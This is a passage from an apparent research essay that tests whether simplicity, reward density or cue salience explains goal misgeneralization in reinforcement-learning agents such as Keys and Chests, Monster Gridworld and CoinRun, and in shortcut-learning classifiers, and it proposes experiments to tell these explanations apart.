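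A better test would supply the same mazes with hue, saturation and brightness as the three numbers for each pixel, so that yellow becomes a value in a single channel. If agents adopt the goal with the shortest description in terms of the network's input, more of them should seek yellow itself, and the choice between a yellow gem and a green line should vary less from seed to seed. If the agents still split as before, the choice of channel would not explain the split. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used the red, green and blue encoding throughout, so their results do not settle this.

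## Does simplicity explain the agents that collect too many keys and shields?

In the coin, cheese and yellow-line experiments, the proxy merely accompanied the reward. By contrast, the agent in Keys and Chests needs keys to open chests, and the agent in Monster Gridworld needs shields for protection. Both agents kept collecting these objects after they had stopped being useful. The simplicity hypothesis could explain this, because a rule without a stopping condition is shorter than a rule with one.

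### Keys and Chests

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although only half of the keys were useful. Occasionally it headed for the keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the run trying to collect them.

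Langosco and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but they plot the average reward during training, which is much lower on the test mazes than on the training mazes. The comparison is fair only if the agent can open about as many chests in both. It can open at most three chests whether a maze has 3 keys and 6 chests or 6 keys and 3 chests.

Collecting surplus keys only slightly reduces the agent's discounted reward by itself. At a discount of 0.999 per step, a 50-step detour lowers the value of a later reward by about 5%. If the maximum reward was similar in both kinds of maze, a large drop in reward suggests that the agent left chests unopened.

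### The rules that work in training

In a training maze with 3 keys and 6 chests, unopened chests outnumber the keys the agent is holding by six before it picks up its first key. Each key it collects reduces this surplus by one, and opening a chest leaves it unchanged because that uses up one key and one chest. The surplus is therefore five before the second key and four before the third. There is always a chest for the next key, so every key brings a reward unless the agent is still holding it when the run ends.

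An agent could also follow the rule "collect a key only while unopened chests outnumber the keys in hand". In this maze the condition is always true, so the agent would act the same way and earn the same reward without it. In a test maze with 6 keys and 3 chests, the condition becomes false after the third key, so an agent with the condition would stop collecting there and an agent without it would continue.

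To compare lengths, we add a few words to the invented language. IF takes a condition and two targets, AND joins two conditions, and LESS compares two numbers. KEYS-HELD, KEYS-LEFT and CHESTS-LEFT are numbers that count as true when they are above zero. Each word still takes 4 bits.

| Rule | Length | Full reward in training? | Test maze with 6 keys and 3 chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to keys only | 12 bits | No | Collects 6 keys, opens chests only in passing |
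| Go to keys until none are left, then to chests | 24 bits | Yes | Collects 6 keys, then opens 3 chests |
| Go to a chest when holding a key, otherwise to a key | 24 bits | Yes | Collects 3 keys and opens 3 chests |
| Go to keys while any are left and chests outnumber the keys held, otherwise to chests | 40 bits | Yes | Collects 3 keys and opens 3 chests |

"Go to keys only" and "Go to chests only" are the shortest rules in the table, but both fail in training. An agent that follows the first may open a chest on its way to the next key, but it has no reason to visit a chest after collecting the last key, so it misses at least one reward in three. An agent that follows the second does worse because it finds keys only by accident. The simplicity hypothesis therefore predicts that agents will learn the shortest rule that works in training.

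Two rules tie for that place, apart from small differences in how soon the rewards arrive. One collects surplus keys in the test, and the other alternates between keys and chests and does exactly what the designers intended. Simplicity therefore doesn't explain the surplus keys. It can explain why the agent did not compare the number of keys with the number of chests, because a rule that does so is 16 bits longer, or 65,536 times less probable.

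The tie also depends on which words the language has. If it had a word for "the first of these that exists", the keys-first rule would shrink to 20 bits and simplicity would favour it by 16 to 1. Nothing rules out such a word, but adding it after seeing the result would be suspiciously convenient.

### Which goal did the agent learn?

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". This description has no definite length until someone specifies when the agent visits chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who remade the environment in 2025, describe a misgeneralizing agent as one that prioritizes collecting keys more than it needs to in order to open the chests. Their description doesn't specify when the agent visits chests either.

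A reader who commented on the researchers' announcement of the experiment suggested another description, "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", and asked whether the agent did go on to open all the chests when it wasn't stuck on the keys in the display. That description is the keys-first rule in the table, and it is more definite than the researchers' own.

The low test reward counts against the reader's version. An agent that collects every key and then opens every chest still gets all the reward, but later, so its score should hardly fall unless the run ends before it finishes. However, some of the drop could come from runs in which the agent chased the displayed keys, even if it followed the keys-first rule the rest of the time. The most direct check would be to look only at what the agent does after it picks up the last key. If the reader's description is right, it should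 head for the remaining chests, whereas under the researchers' description it could wander.

Similarly, the original 2019 proposal for this environment recommended programming one agent to collect keys as efficiently as possible and another to open chests as efficiently as possible, then seeing which one the trained agent resembled. A third agent, programmed to follow the keys-first rule, would also be useful for this comparison.

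Two years before the experiment, the proposal also predicted that the trained agent would pursue keys, because chests would be so common in training that the agent would nearly always run into one on its way to the next key. The proposal called the key goal simple but did not rank it against rules that also earn full reward.

The agent's moving toward the displayed keys makes its goal harder to describe, because an agent whose goal was to possess keys would have no reason to approach ones it already had. The goal may have been closer to "go to anything that looks like a key", which is shorter because it doesn't specify where the key is. But the display was also there in training, and the agent still earned high reward, so it must usually have been able to leave the displayed keys alone.

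### Shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues describe Monster Gridworld in *Goal Misgeneralization*as a 14-by-14 grid that starts with 5 monsters, 5 shields and 5 apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time it collides with a monster. If it is holding a shield, it loses no points, and the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The agent can hold up to 10 shields. Monsters chase it and have a 20% chance each turn of moving twice, so on average they are faster than the agent.

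The researchers trained agents on runs of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on runs of 200. For each training length, they trained ten agents with different seeds, discarded the best and the worst, and averaged the results of the other eight over 100 runs each.

Agents trained on 25-step runs collected more shields and fewer apples in the test than agents trained on 200-step runs. Agents trained on 100-step runs behaved almost identically to the 200-step agents, and once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to the monsters in training, which are almost always present during the first 25 steps but absent for parts of longer runs.

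"Collect only apples" fails in training. In an example run that the researchers illustrate, monsters cost an unshielded agent 4 points in three steps. "Collect only shields" protects the agent but earns nothing. At least three rules might work:

- Go to the nearest apple or shield (20 bits).
- Go to shields while any are left, otherwise to apples (24 bits).
- Go to shields while monsters are left, otherwise to apples (24 bits).

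There are also longer rules, such as collecting exactly five shields, one for each monster, and then only apples. "Collect both" is the shortest of the three above and is favored 16 to 1 over each of the others. The ranking stays the same if we treat object positions as given, which is reasonable because the agent's input has a separate layer for each kind of object. This removes FIND from every rule and leaves the differences in length unchanged.

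But "collect both" may not earn enough reward in training to be a candidate. The best policy concentrates on shields while there are monsters, and Shah and colleagues report that trained agents focused on shields in the first 25 steps. An agent that treated apples and shields alike would not. Without "collect both", the other two rules tie, and one of them is the intended behaviour.

The test results do not show which rule the agents learned. Shah and colleagues place the 25-step agents in the middle of a spectrum from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters are present. If "collect both" is the simplest rule, each agent should be in the middle. If the other two rules tie for simplest, about half the agents should be at each end, which would also put their average in the middle. The published averages cannot distinguish these possibilities, but results for each seed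 could, including those for the two agents per group that the researchers discarded.

A third possibility is that each agent preferred shields strongly when monsters were around and weakly otherwise. This would fit both the early focus on shields and the later mixture, but it takes more words to state than any of the three rules. The simplicity prediction would then fail here, much as it did for the maze agent trained with cheese in the top right 5-by-5 block.

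The paper describes the learned goal in two ways. Its summary of the examples gives the goal as "collect apples and shields", while its discussion of the spectrum describes the extreme case as a constant preference for shields over apples. These are different goals, and their descriptions differ in length. Both can be correct under the definition Shah and colleagues use, since several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour in a given setting. That definition is sensible for goal misgeneralization, but ranking goals by simplicity requires one description for each agent.

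The test also changes more than the number of monsters. By step 100, an agent trained on 25-step episodes has run four times as long as it ever did in training, and it may hold more shields than it has held before. Starting the agent with no shields on a grid without monsters would show whether the absence of monsters alone makes it collect too many shields.

### Counting goals instead of rules

These comparisons are between rules for acting, and comparing goals gives a different answer. Suppose the agent has a planner that already encodes the fact that keys open chests. The intended goal, "chests", is then shorter than the learned goal, "keys and chests", so if agents adopted the simplest goal, this agent should have ignored surplus keys.

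In Monster Gridworld, the intended goal is to collect apples and avoid monster attacks, and the learned goal is to collect apples and shields. Each goal involves two kinds of object, so they are about equally simple. The intended goal doesn't need a rule to collect shields only "while monsters remain", because a good planner can work out when a shield is useful.

Simplicity could therefore favour collecting too many keys or shields only if it is measured by the length of the whole policy, including any planning. That is plausible for small networks. Working out from "open chests" that a sixth key is useless takes some computation, which a network avoids if it simply heads for keys. Langosco and colleagues call keys an instrumental goal, meaning that they are useful only as a means to the intended one, but pursuing them for their own sake loses no reward in training.

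### Does the proxy succeed more often?

Langosco and colleagues instead suggest that agents learn to collect keys because this proxy is "less sparse" than the intended goal of opening chests, so the agent achieves it more often. Opening a chest uses up a key, so in any run the agent collects at least as many keys as it opens chests. The difference should be largest early in training, when the agent wanders more or less at random. If it finds a key in 40% of runs and then a chest in half of those (invented numbers), it collects a key in twice as many runs as it opens a chest.

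The idea comes from research on designing rewards. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) describes the "optimal reward problem", which is to find the reward an agent should learn from to earn as much as possible of another reward, the one that defines the task. Langosco and colleagues note that agents with limited experience or computing power often do better on the true reward when they train on a proxy. They compare this with evolution, which optimizes for descendants but produced people who care about food.

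In that research, however, the agent receives the proxy reward. Here, picking up a key gives no reward, so it isn't obvious how the density of "collect keys" could affect training. The critic may be the link, because once it has learned that holding a key usually leads to a reward of 10, its estimate rises as soon as the agent picks one up. If a chest is 50 steps away, the discounted reward is about 9.5. PPO reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic estimated, so it can reinforce picking up a key long before the agent opens a chest. This mechanism is a guess, since Langosco and colleagues analysed the critic only in CoinRun.

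Density and simplicity often make the same prediction because removing a condition from a rule makes the rule shorter and lets more events count as successes. "Collect shields" is shorter than "collect shields while monsters remain", and the agent can succeed at it whether or not monsters remain. Likewise, for the tree-chopping agent, "chop any tree" is both shorter and denser than "chop only when enough trees remain".

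The explanations differ when two rules are equally long, as the keys-first and alternating rules in the table are. Simplicity doesn't predict which of these the agent will learn, but density gives a reason why it would be drawn to keys. Density therefore explains slightly more about Keys and Chests.

Changing the training mazes could further separate the explanations based on density and rule length. Suppose there are 3 keys and 18 chests, and each key opens three chests before it breaks. Every key is still useful, and the keys-first and alternating rules are as long as before. But a successful run now includes nine openings and only three pickups, so opening chests is the denser goal. If density causes the hoarding, agents trained this way should collect fewer surplus keys in the test. If the hoarding depends on rule length, they should collect about as many as before. The agent should also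 start with a key in hand, because otherwise its first success would still have to be a pickup.

Changing simplicity while keeping density fixed is harder. Making keys more difficult to recognize would lengthen every rule that works, because they all involve keys. Monster Gridworld is more promising, because only one of the rival rules depends on whether any monsters remain. Researchers could train one group of agents with an extra input that gives the number of monsters left, and another group that can see only the monsters nearby. Checking whether any remain would take less computation for the first group, while shields and apples would be as common as before. The simplicity explanation predicts that the second group would collect more shields after the last monster is gone, and the density explanation predicts no difference.

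## How much contrary evidence makes an agent give up the proxy?

The CoinRun agent never lost reward in training by ignoring the coin. Researchers have also trained agents on mixtures that include some distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy can reduce reward. Researchers can use these mixtures to test the simplicity hypothesis quantitatively. If an agent prefers the proxy because it is simpler, then it should take more distinguishing levels to overcome that preference when the gap in complexity between the two goals is larger.

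### Weighing a longer hypothesis against unexplained data

A two-part code describes data by first stating a hypothesis and then stating whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. Its total length in bits is

L(h) + Σ −log₂ P(outcome | h)

where L(h) is the description length of the hypothesis h and the sum runs over every outcome in the data. An outcome that h predicts with certainty adds nothing. An outcome to which h gave a probability of 1/32 adds 5 bits. The best hypothesis is the one with the shortest total, so a longer hypothesis can win if it leaves less unexplained.

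Suppose the intended goal takes 2,000 bits more to describe than the proxy, and each episode that contradicts the proxy adds 5 bits to the proxy's total description length. The proxy's total stays shorter until 2,000 / 5 = 400 episodes have contradicted it. The switch to the intended goal then comes after 20,000 episodes if 2% of them contradict the proxy, or after 400,000 if 0.1% do.

| Extra bits for the intended goal | Contradicting episodes needed | Total episodes at a 2% share | Total episodes at a 0.1% share |
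|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| 4,000 | 800 | 40,000 | 800,000 |

The first row uses the difference in length between "move right" and "find the coin and go to it" in the 16-word language. Two contradictions would be enough to offset that difference, which is hard to believe for a network that trains for millions of steps. Counting words may still rank the goals correctly, but we can't use it to estimate how much evidence a network needs to give up the proxy.

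Assuming a fixed penalty of 5 bits per contradiction is also too simple. The rarer contradictions are, the more confidently a well-calibrated hypothesis predicts, and the larger the penalty for each one. If there is only a yes-or-no outcome to predict, the penalty per contradiction is about 7.1 bits when 2% of episodes contradict the hypothesis and 11.4 bits when 0.1% do, including the small penalty for hedging on all the other episodes. Closing a gap of 2,000 bits then takes about 14,000 episodes at 2% and 175,000 at 0.1%. Making contradictions 20 times rarer therefore multiplies the training needed by about 12, rather than the 20 that a fixed penalty would give.

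### Do networks switch where the code predicts?

Marty and colleagues tested this kind of calculation on classifiers. The first part of the code has a fixed length and the second grows with each example, so the total length for each hypothesis increases linearly with the size of the dataset. A simple hypothesis that predicts poorly starts with a shorter total than a more complex and accurate one, but its total grows faster. The calculation predicts that the classifier will switch to the more complex hypothesis at the dataset size where the two totals are equal.

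In one benchmark, a network sees a handwritten digit and must decide whether it is 5 or more. The digit is red or green, and its colour also indicates the answer, but one version of the benchmark reverses the colour code in a quarter of the images. In that version, a hypothesis that relies on colour needs about 0.81 bits per image to encode the answers, while one that relies on the digit's shape needs almost none once the network has learned it. The theory predicts that networks will use colour when they have few images and shape when they have many.

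In another version, shape becomes the simpler but less accurate hypothesis. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so shape gives the right answer only 85% of the time. They also reversed the colour code in half the images, which makes colour useless by itself. A watermark in a column of pixels at the edge of each image shows which colour code applies, but to use it, a network has to memorize up to 200 random patterns. A network should therefore rely on shape, the feature its designers wanted, until it has enough training data, and then switch to the more accurate combination of colour and watermark.

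To measure how complex a feature is, Marty and colleagues shuffled the other features so that only this one carried information. They then trained networks on larger and larger samples. For each network, they measured how much worse it predicted the next batch of images than the final network did, and they added up these differences. The total estimates how many bits are needed to describe what the final network learned.

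The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across all the settings the researchers tried. The code predicts a sudden switch, and although the networks switched gradually, the change centred on the predicted point. When the researchers increased the number of watermark patterns, the networks switched to the watermark later, as the theory predicts. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake.) We would want this kind of result for agents, because the researchers changed only the complexity of a feature, whereas in the contest between colour and shape they varied only how reliable colour was.

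On this measure, though, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. So the finding is that the number of examples a network needs to learn a feature in isolation predicts when that feature will displace a rival. This doesn't separate simplicity from early learnability. The evidence also comes from small networks with two hidden layers, because the measurement requires training a new network for every sample size.

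### From labelled images to an agent's experience

The theory assumes that the examples are independent draws from a fixed source and that each comes with the right answer, but neither is true for an agent.

If an agent that runs right hits a coin in the middle of the level by accident, that level doesn't count as evidence against running right. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested on 50,000 levels with moved coins collected 59% of the coins while mostly running right. At that rate, it would take at least 980 levels with moved coins to produce the 400 contradictions in the example. When the agent misses the coin, it gets no reward but isn't told that it should have gone for the coin, whereas a classifier gets the correct label after every mistake.

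Lost reward is also hard to convert into bits. A policy chooses actions and does not predict rewards, so the 5 bits in the example have no direct counterpart. The critic does predict rewards, but in CoinRun it learned a different proxy from the actor's. A two-part code adds up the evidence from a whole dataset, but Langosco and colleagues trained with PPO, making three passes over each batch of experience before collecting a new one. So earlier contradictions affected later training only through the changes they left in the weights.

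The agent's own behaviour also determines how much contrary evidence it encounters. The clearest example is the tree-chopping agent in *Goal Misgeneralization*, which learned throughout a single unending run. At first it acted at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees and any improvement at chopping brought more reward. Nothing contradicted the goal of chopping as fast as possible until the agent became good enough to destroy nearly all the trees. A long period of almost no reward followed. The agent then learned to leave the last one to three trees alone, and eventually it chopped readily only when there were seven or more.

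In other runs, the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero. The agent still drove the trees extinct, and from then on no behaviour could earn reward, so it could not learn from the mistake. The number of contradictions would help little in predicting either outcome, because it depends on how skilled the agent has become and on whether its environment survives.

Mixing distinguishing levels into the training set partly solves this problem, because the researchers then control which levels the agent gets. They still don't control what it does in them.

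### Moving the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents that differed in how often the coin was in a random place. Placing it randomly on just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and doing so more often helped further. With 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later wrote that randomizing this share "prevents" the failure, which seems too strong. A commenter on the original announcement put the reduction at a factor of three.

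The smallest nonzero share of moved-coin episodes that Langosco and colleagues tried was 2%, so their sweep gives only an upper limit on the evidence required. If an episode takes 200 steps (an invented figure), 200 million steps make a million episodes, 20,000 of them with a moved coin. At 5 bits each, these could outweigh any simplicity gap of up to 100,000 bits between the proxy and the intended goal, so the result rules out very little.

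In the maze, the cheese was placed at random within a top-right region, whose size varied from 1 to 16 between training runs. Agents trained with larger regions did better when tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze, but agents still used location as a proxy unless their training region was quite large.

The 5-by-5 agent behaves roughly as if its goal were "go to the cheese if it is near the corner". No training level distinguishes this proxy from "go to the cheese", however long the training lasts, so the agent looks resistant to evidence but has seen none against this proxy. Up to 24 of the region's 25 squares are away from the corner, so as many as 96% of the levels could distinguish "go to the cheese" from a different proxy, "go to the corner".

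The same reader had noticed that very few examples were enough to correct CoinRun agents, which seems to count against the simplicity hypothesis. Getting to the corner of a maze feels much more complex than always moving right, so the gap between the proxy and the intended goal should be larger in CoinRun, and one might expect CoinRun agents to need more examples than maze agents. The gap is also larger in CoinRun when measured by word counts, at 4 to 8 bits compared with at most 4 in the maze with a fixed corner.

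However, these two sweeps don't allow a fair comparison of the games, because a moved coin could be anywhere on a level, whereas the cheese never left its region in training. For that, we need training mazes where the cheese is usually in the corner but occasionally anywhere.

### When does ordinary training give up the proxy?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built such a maze and two other environments. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish usually share a square, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. Their version of Keys and Chests usually has 3 keys and 10 chests, but distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training, α, from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

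The table gives the approximate share at which ordinary training, with a fixed mixture of levels, stopped producing goal misgeneralization. The last column is a rough calculation from the training settings. Each round of training used 256 levels and 32,768 steps, so 200 million steps cover about 1.56 million levels. The Keys and Chests agents trained for twice as long.

| Environment | Distinguishing levels | Share needed | Distinguishing levels met in training |
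|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese anywhere in the maze | About 10% | About 156,000 |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% | About 16,000 |
| Keys and Chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% | About 310,000 |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on the usual kind of level. On distinguishing levels, they scored highly on the proxy and poorly on the intended goal, so a lack of skill does not explain their failure on the intended goal.

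In Cheese in the Corner, agents also gave up the proxy gradually, as the classifiers did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one agent from each setting and tested it on 122 copies of a maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents trained on a larger share of distinguishing levels reached the cheese in more of the positions, but some still failed to reach it in others.

The maze results support the reader's observation. CoinRun agents improved greatly with 2% contrary evidence, while the maze agents needed about 10%, although both trained for 200 million steps. Counting the words needed to describe each goal doesn't explain the difference. The maze is always the same size and the agent receives the cheese's position in a separate grid, so the corner and the cheese's position can each count as one word, and the two goals' descriptions are equally long. If word count determined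 how much evidence was needed, the maze agents should have needed less than the CoinRun agents.

There are two ways to defend the simplicity hypothesis here. First, the policies may differ in complexity even if the goals don't. Walls fill only about a quarter of the squares in this maze, so an agent can often reach the corner by moving up and left, while reaching cheese at an arbitrary position takes more general navigation. Second, a moved coin and a moved piece of cheese may provide different amounts of evidence. An agent that runs right bumps into many coins, so it can soon learn that a coin in the middle of a level brings reward, whereas an agent that walks to the corner probably finds stray cheese less often.

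That second point applies to the whole table. The number of contradictions needed depends on the complexity gap divided by the reward lost per contradiction, and the sweeps measure neither. In Cheese on a Dish, reaching the dish ends the episode, so an agent that goes there first is certain to lose the cheese. In Keys and Chests, an agent that collects too many keys may only open its chests late. This difference in lost reward could fully account for a tenfold difference in the share of contradictions needed.

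### Is there a threshold without simplicity?

The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues gives another reason to expect a threshold. Under it, training can accept a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere whenever α is no larger than the training error ε. If distinguishing levels make up a share β of deployment, and some policy optimal for the proxy loses more than C (on a scale from 0 to 1) on each of them, then at least one acceptable policy falls short of the best achievable reward in deployment by more than βC. With α = 0.001, β = 1 and C = 0.5, that policy loses at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.5 in deployment.

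This argument doesn't depend on complexity, so imperfect training could produce a threshold in a sweep whichever goal is simpler. A threshold alone is therefore not evidence for the simplicity hypothesis. But the theorem doesn't model inductive bias, so it doesn't replace that hypothesis.

In the theorem, whether an agent gives up the proxy depends on the share of distinguishing levels relative to the training error. In the two-part code, it depends on the number of contradictions, so longer training can make up for a smaller share. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in Cheese on a Dish for up to 1.5 billion steps, with three seeds per setting. At a share of 0.1%, the agents still misgeneralized after 200 million steps but gradually stopped as training continued. At smaller shares, extra training brought diminishing returns.

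A fixed requirement of several thousand contradictions would explain all of these results. At a 0.1% share, an agent meets about 1,600 distinguishing levels in 200 million steps, too few to correct it. In 1.5 billion steps it meets about 12,000, close to the 16,000 that were enough at a 1% share. At 0.01%, even 1.5 billion steps provide only about 1,200, fewer than the 1,600 that failed at 0.1%.

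These results are consistent with both the two-part code and the theorem because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, longer training should also reduce the training error ε. Distinguishing the two accounts would require changing the complexity of a goal while keeping the levels and rewards the same.

### Six copies of the dish

An experiment in the appendices of the same paper comes close to this. Agents in Cheese on a Dish receive a stack of 15-by-15 grids of 0s and 1s. One grid marks the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese. In the main experiments, six identical grids mark the dish.

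Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the copies to bias the agents toward the dish and produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. With a single grid for each object, nothing in the input favours either one. The environment is therefore a poor test of which goals agents prefer by default, but a good test of how a known bias affects the amount of evidence needed to make an agent give up the proxy.

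They varied the number of copies. With one copy, ordinary training was somewhat robust to misgeneralization even when levels that distinguished the proxy from the intended goal were rare. Additional copies made the agents significantly more likely to misgeneralize. The levels and rewards were the same, so the amount of contrary evidence cannot explain the difference. The theorem cannot explain it either, unless the copies also changed the training error.

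At a share of zero, nothing in training distinguishes the cheese from the dish, so with one copy, an agent with no preference should reach the cheese first about half the time. A moderate score in that case does not mean that the agent learned the intended goal.

Whether the copies make the dish a simpler goal depends on the measure. "Path to dish-position" and "path to cheese-position" both take 8 bits, however many times the dish's position appears in the input. A count of words therefore wrongly predicts that the copies will have no effect. The argument from parameter space correctly predicts an effect. With six grids, the network can detect the dish through six sets of weights, so more settings of its weights should produce a policy that goes there. The effect is also consistent with salience, since repeating a signal makes it more prominent in the input.

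A cleaner test would adapt the watermark experiment. The cheese could take one of K random patterns, all of the same size and contrast, while the corner stays the same. A larger K would make the intended goal longer to describe, but not the proxy. If the simplicity hypothesis is right, the number of distinguishing levels needed to make the agent give up the proxy should rise with K. Early learnability also predicts a rise, because the agent would see each pattern less often. Researchers could reduce this problem by first training the network to recognize all K patterns in a separate task, though that might also make the intended goal simpler for the network.

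### Training where the agent does worst

Agents can also give up a proxy when contrary evidence is extremely rare, if the training method searches for it. Regret is the difference between what a policy earns on a level and the most any policy could earn there. An agent that walks to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret also earns within ε of the maximum in deployment, whatever the mixture of levels. The result assumes the training method can reach every kind of level and the reward is correct on all of them.

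They tested two methods that approximate this. Both keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train the agent on them repeatedly. The first, prioritized level replay, reuses only levels it has drawn from the training mixture. The second, ACCEL, also makes altered copies, for example by moving walls while leaving the cheese in place. In Cheese in the Corner, both methods prevented goal misgeneralization at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed.

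When the researchers gave ACCEL the exact regret of each level, it was robust in all three environments whenever the share of levels that distinguish the goals was above zero. The smallest such share was 1 in 100,000, or only about 16 of 1.56 million sampled levels. ACCEL can turn these few into many similar levels. In a variant where its edits could also move the cheese freely, it succeeded even at a share of zero.

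It matters that the methods look for regret, not just low reward, because an unsolvable level gives every policy zero reward and so provides no evidence against the proxy. When the researchers had the methods choose the levels where the agent earned least, typically about 80% of the stored levels in Cheese in the Corner were impossible to solve, compared with 18% of ordinary levels. Agents trained this way failed even when the cheese was in the corner.

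Regret estimates can also be wrong. When the methods didn't have the true maximum reward for a level, they used the highest reward the agent had achieved on it. In Keys and Chests, an agent rarely does well by chance when there are only three chests, so the estimated maximum was too low, and the levels that would have corrected the agent appeared to have little regret. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

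Within each environment, all these methods used the same network design, reward and pair of goals, so any difference in description length between the goals was also the same. Yet in Cheese in the Corner, the share of distinguishing levels needed in the original mixture fell from about 10% to 0.001% or less. A complexity gap can at most predict how many distinguishing levels an agent has to train on, because the way the training method selects levels largely determines how rare they can be in the original mixture.

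## Does the prominence of a cue explain the cases better?

Salience can explain why repeating the dish's position in the input made the Cheese on a Dish agents more likely to go to the dish, which word counts can't. Salience depends on features of the input, such as how large, bright or often repeated a cue is, so it can change while the simplicity of the rule that uses the cue stays the same. If CoinRun drew its coin four times as large, "reach the coin" would still take 12 bits in the invented language, but a network might be more likely to use the coin.

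### Making a cue larger without changing the rule

The clearest evidence that prominence matters by itself comes from classifiers. Hermann and colleagues built datasets in which they could set a feature's predictivity and its availability separately. Each example contains two hidden numbers, z_s for a "shortcut" feature and z_c for a "core" feature, and the network has to decide whether the example belongs to class +1 or class −1. A feature's predictivity is the probability that the sign of its number matches the class. To control availability, the researchers multiplied each number by an amplitude, a, before adding it to the network's 100-dimensional input x:

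x = a_s z_s w_s + a_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions. Raising a feature's amplitude makes it larger in the input without making it more reliable. It also doesn't make the rule more complex, because a network can read either feature with a single flat boundary at any amplitude.

The two numbers tend to rise and fall together, so even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut somewhat. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the ideal classifier did. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the one with the larger amplitude. They could also prefer the less predictive feature if its amplitude was large enough. For example, networks were biased toward a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 when its amplitude was 64 times that of a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9. Deeper networks had a stronger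 bias.

The researchers repeated the test with images, which are closer to what the game-playing agents see. Each image contained a circle and a square in random positions, and each shape's colour encoded one of the two numbers. The rules "go by the circle's colour" and "go by the square's colour" are equally long. The circle covered between 400 and 2,000 pixels. When both predictivities were 0.9, an 18-layer ResNet relied more on the circle the larger it was relative to the square. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased toward it even if it was less predictive.

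Size also mattered in more natural images. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to tell water birds from land birds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. Networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, removed patches of the background or turned the background grey. Enlarging the bird also hides some of the background, so we can't tell from that result alone which change mattered.

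### Linear networks and ReLU networks

Hermann and colleagues also analysed the bias mathematically, for very wide networks with two layers. They asked how much the function a network learns depends on each feature's amplitude. In a linear network, it depends equally on both, so availability causes no bias. In a network with ReLU activations, it depends more on feature 1 than on feature 2 when

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

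where μ is the distance from a class's average to the boundary, in standard deviations. A higher predictivity means a larger μ. If two features are equally predictive, μ is the same for both and the one with the larger amplitude always wins. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 corresponds to 1.04. By this formula, the less predictive feature gets the upper hand once its amplitude is about a quarter larger.

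The proof approximates the mathematics of ReLU networks and assumes that the examples in each class lie close together. It shows the direction of the bias but not its size. In the experiments, networks with linear activations had a smaller bias than those with ReLU or tanh activations, which agrees with the theory.

### One simple cue against many complex ones

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* varies simplicity instead. Each number in the input is a separate feature. For the simple feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one boundary separates them. For a complex feature, the two classes alternate in five or seven bands, so separating them takes four or six boundaries.

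To find out which features the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 249 complex features made no difference. The networks could learn the complex features, since they did so perfectly when the researchers removed the simple one.

Networks also relied on the simple feature alone even when it was right only 95% of the time and 49 complex features were always right. They reached about 95% accuracy on new examples, the best result from 180 combinations of training settings.

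Prominence is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers gave every feature the same range of values and the same gap between neighbouring bands. The simple feature still has a larger typical size, about 0.61 compared with 0.45 for a five-band feature, by a calculation from the published settings. But the complex features filled 249 of the 250 input positions, so a network that relied on whatever took up most of the input would have used them.

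The two papers make a fairly clean pair of tests, since each largely held constant what the other varied. In a second experiment, on "nesting", Hermann and colleagues passed a feature through the layers of a random network before adding it to the input. This makes the feature harder to recover without making it larger, and networks relied more on features with less nesting. Availability in their sense therefore covers complexity as well as prominence.

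| Experiment | What varied | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hermann and colleagues, amplitude | Size of the feature in the input | One boundary for each feature |
| Hermann and colleagues, nesting | Number of random layers the feature passed through | Amplitude |
| *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* | Number of boundaries: one, four or six | Range of values and gap between bands |

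Another experiment in *Pitfalls* is less well controlled. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in one half and a photograph of a car or a truck in the other, and either half is enough to identify the class. Four image-recognition networks relied entirely on the digit. The halves are the same size, but a white digit on black has much more contrast than most photographs, so salience and simplicity both predict this result. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same dataset and reports finding networks that do use the photographs. Its method treats the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis as the most important features. The digit's dominance may therefore depend on how one trains or analyses the networks.

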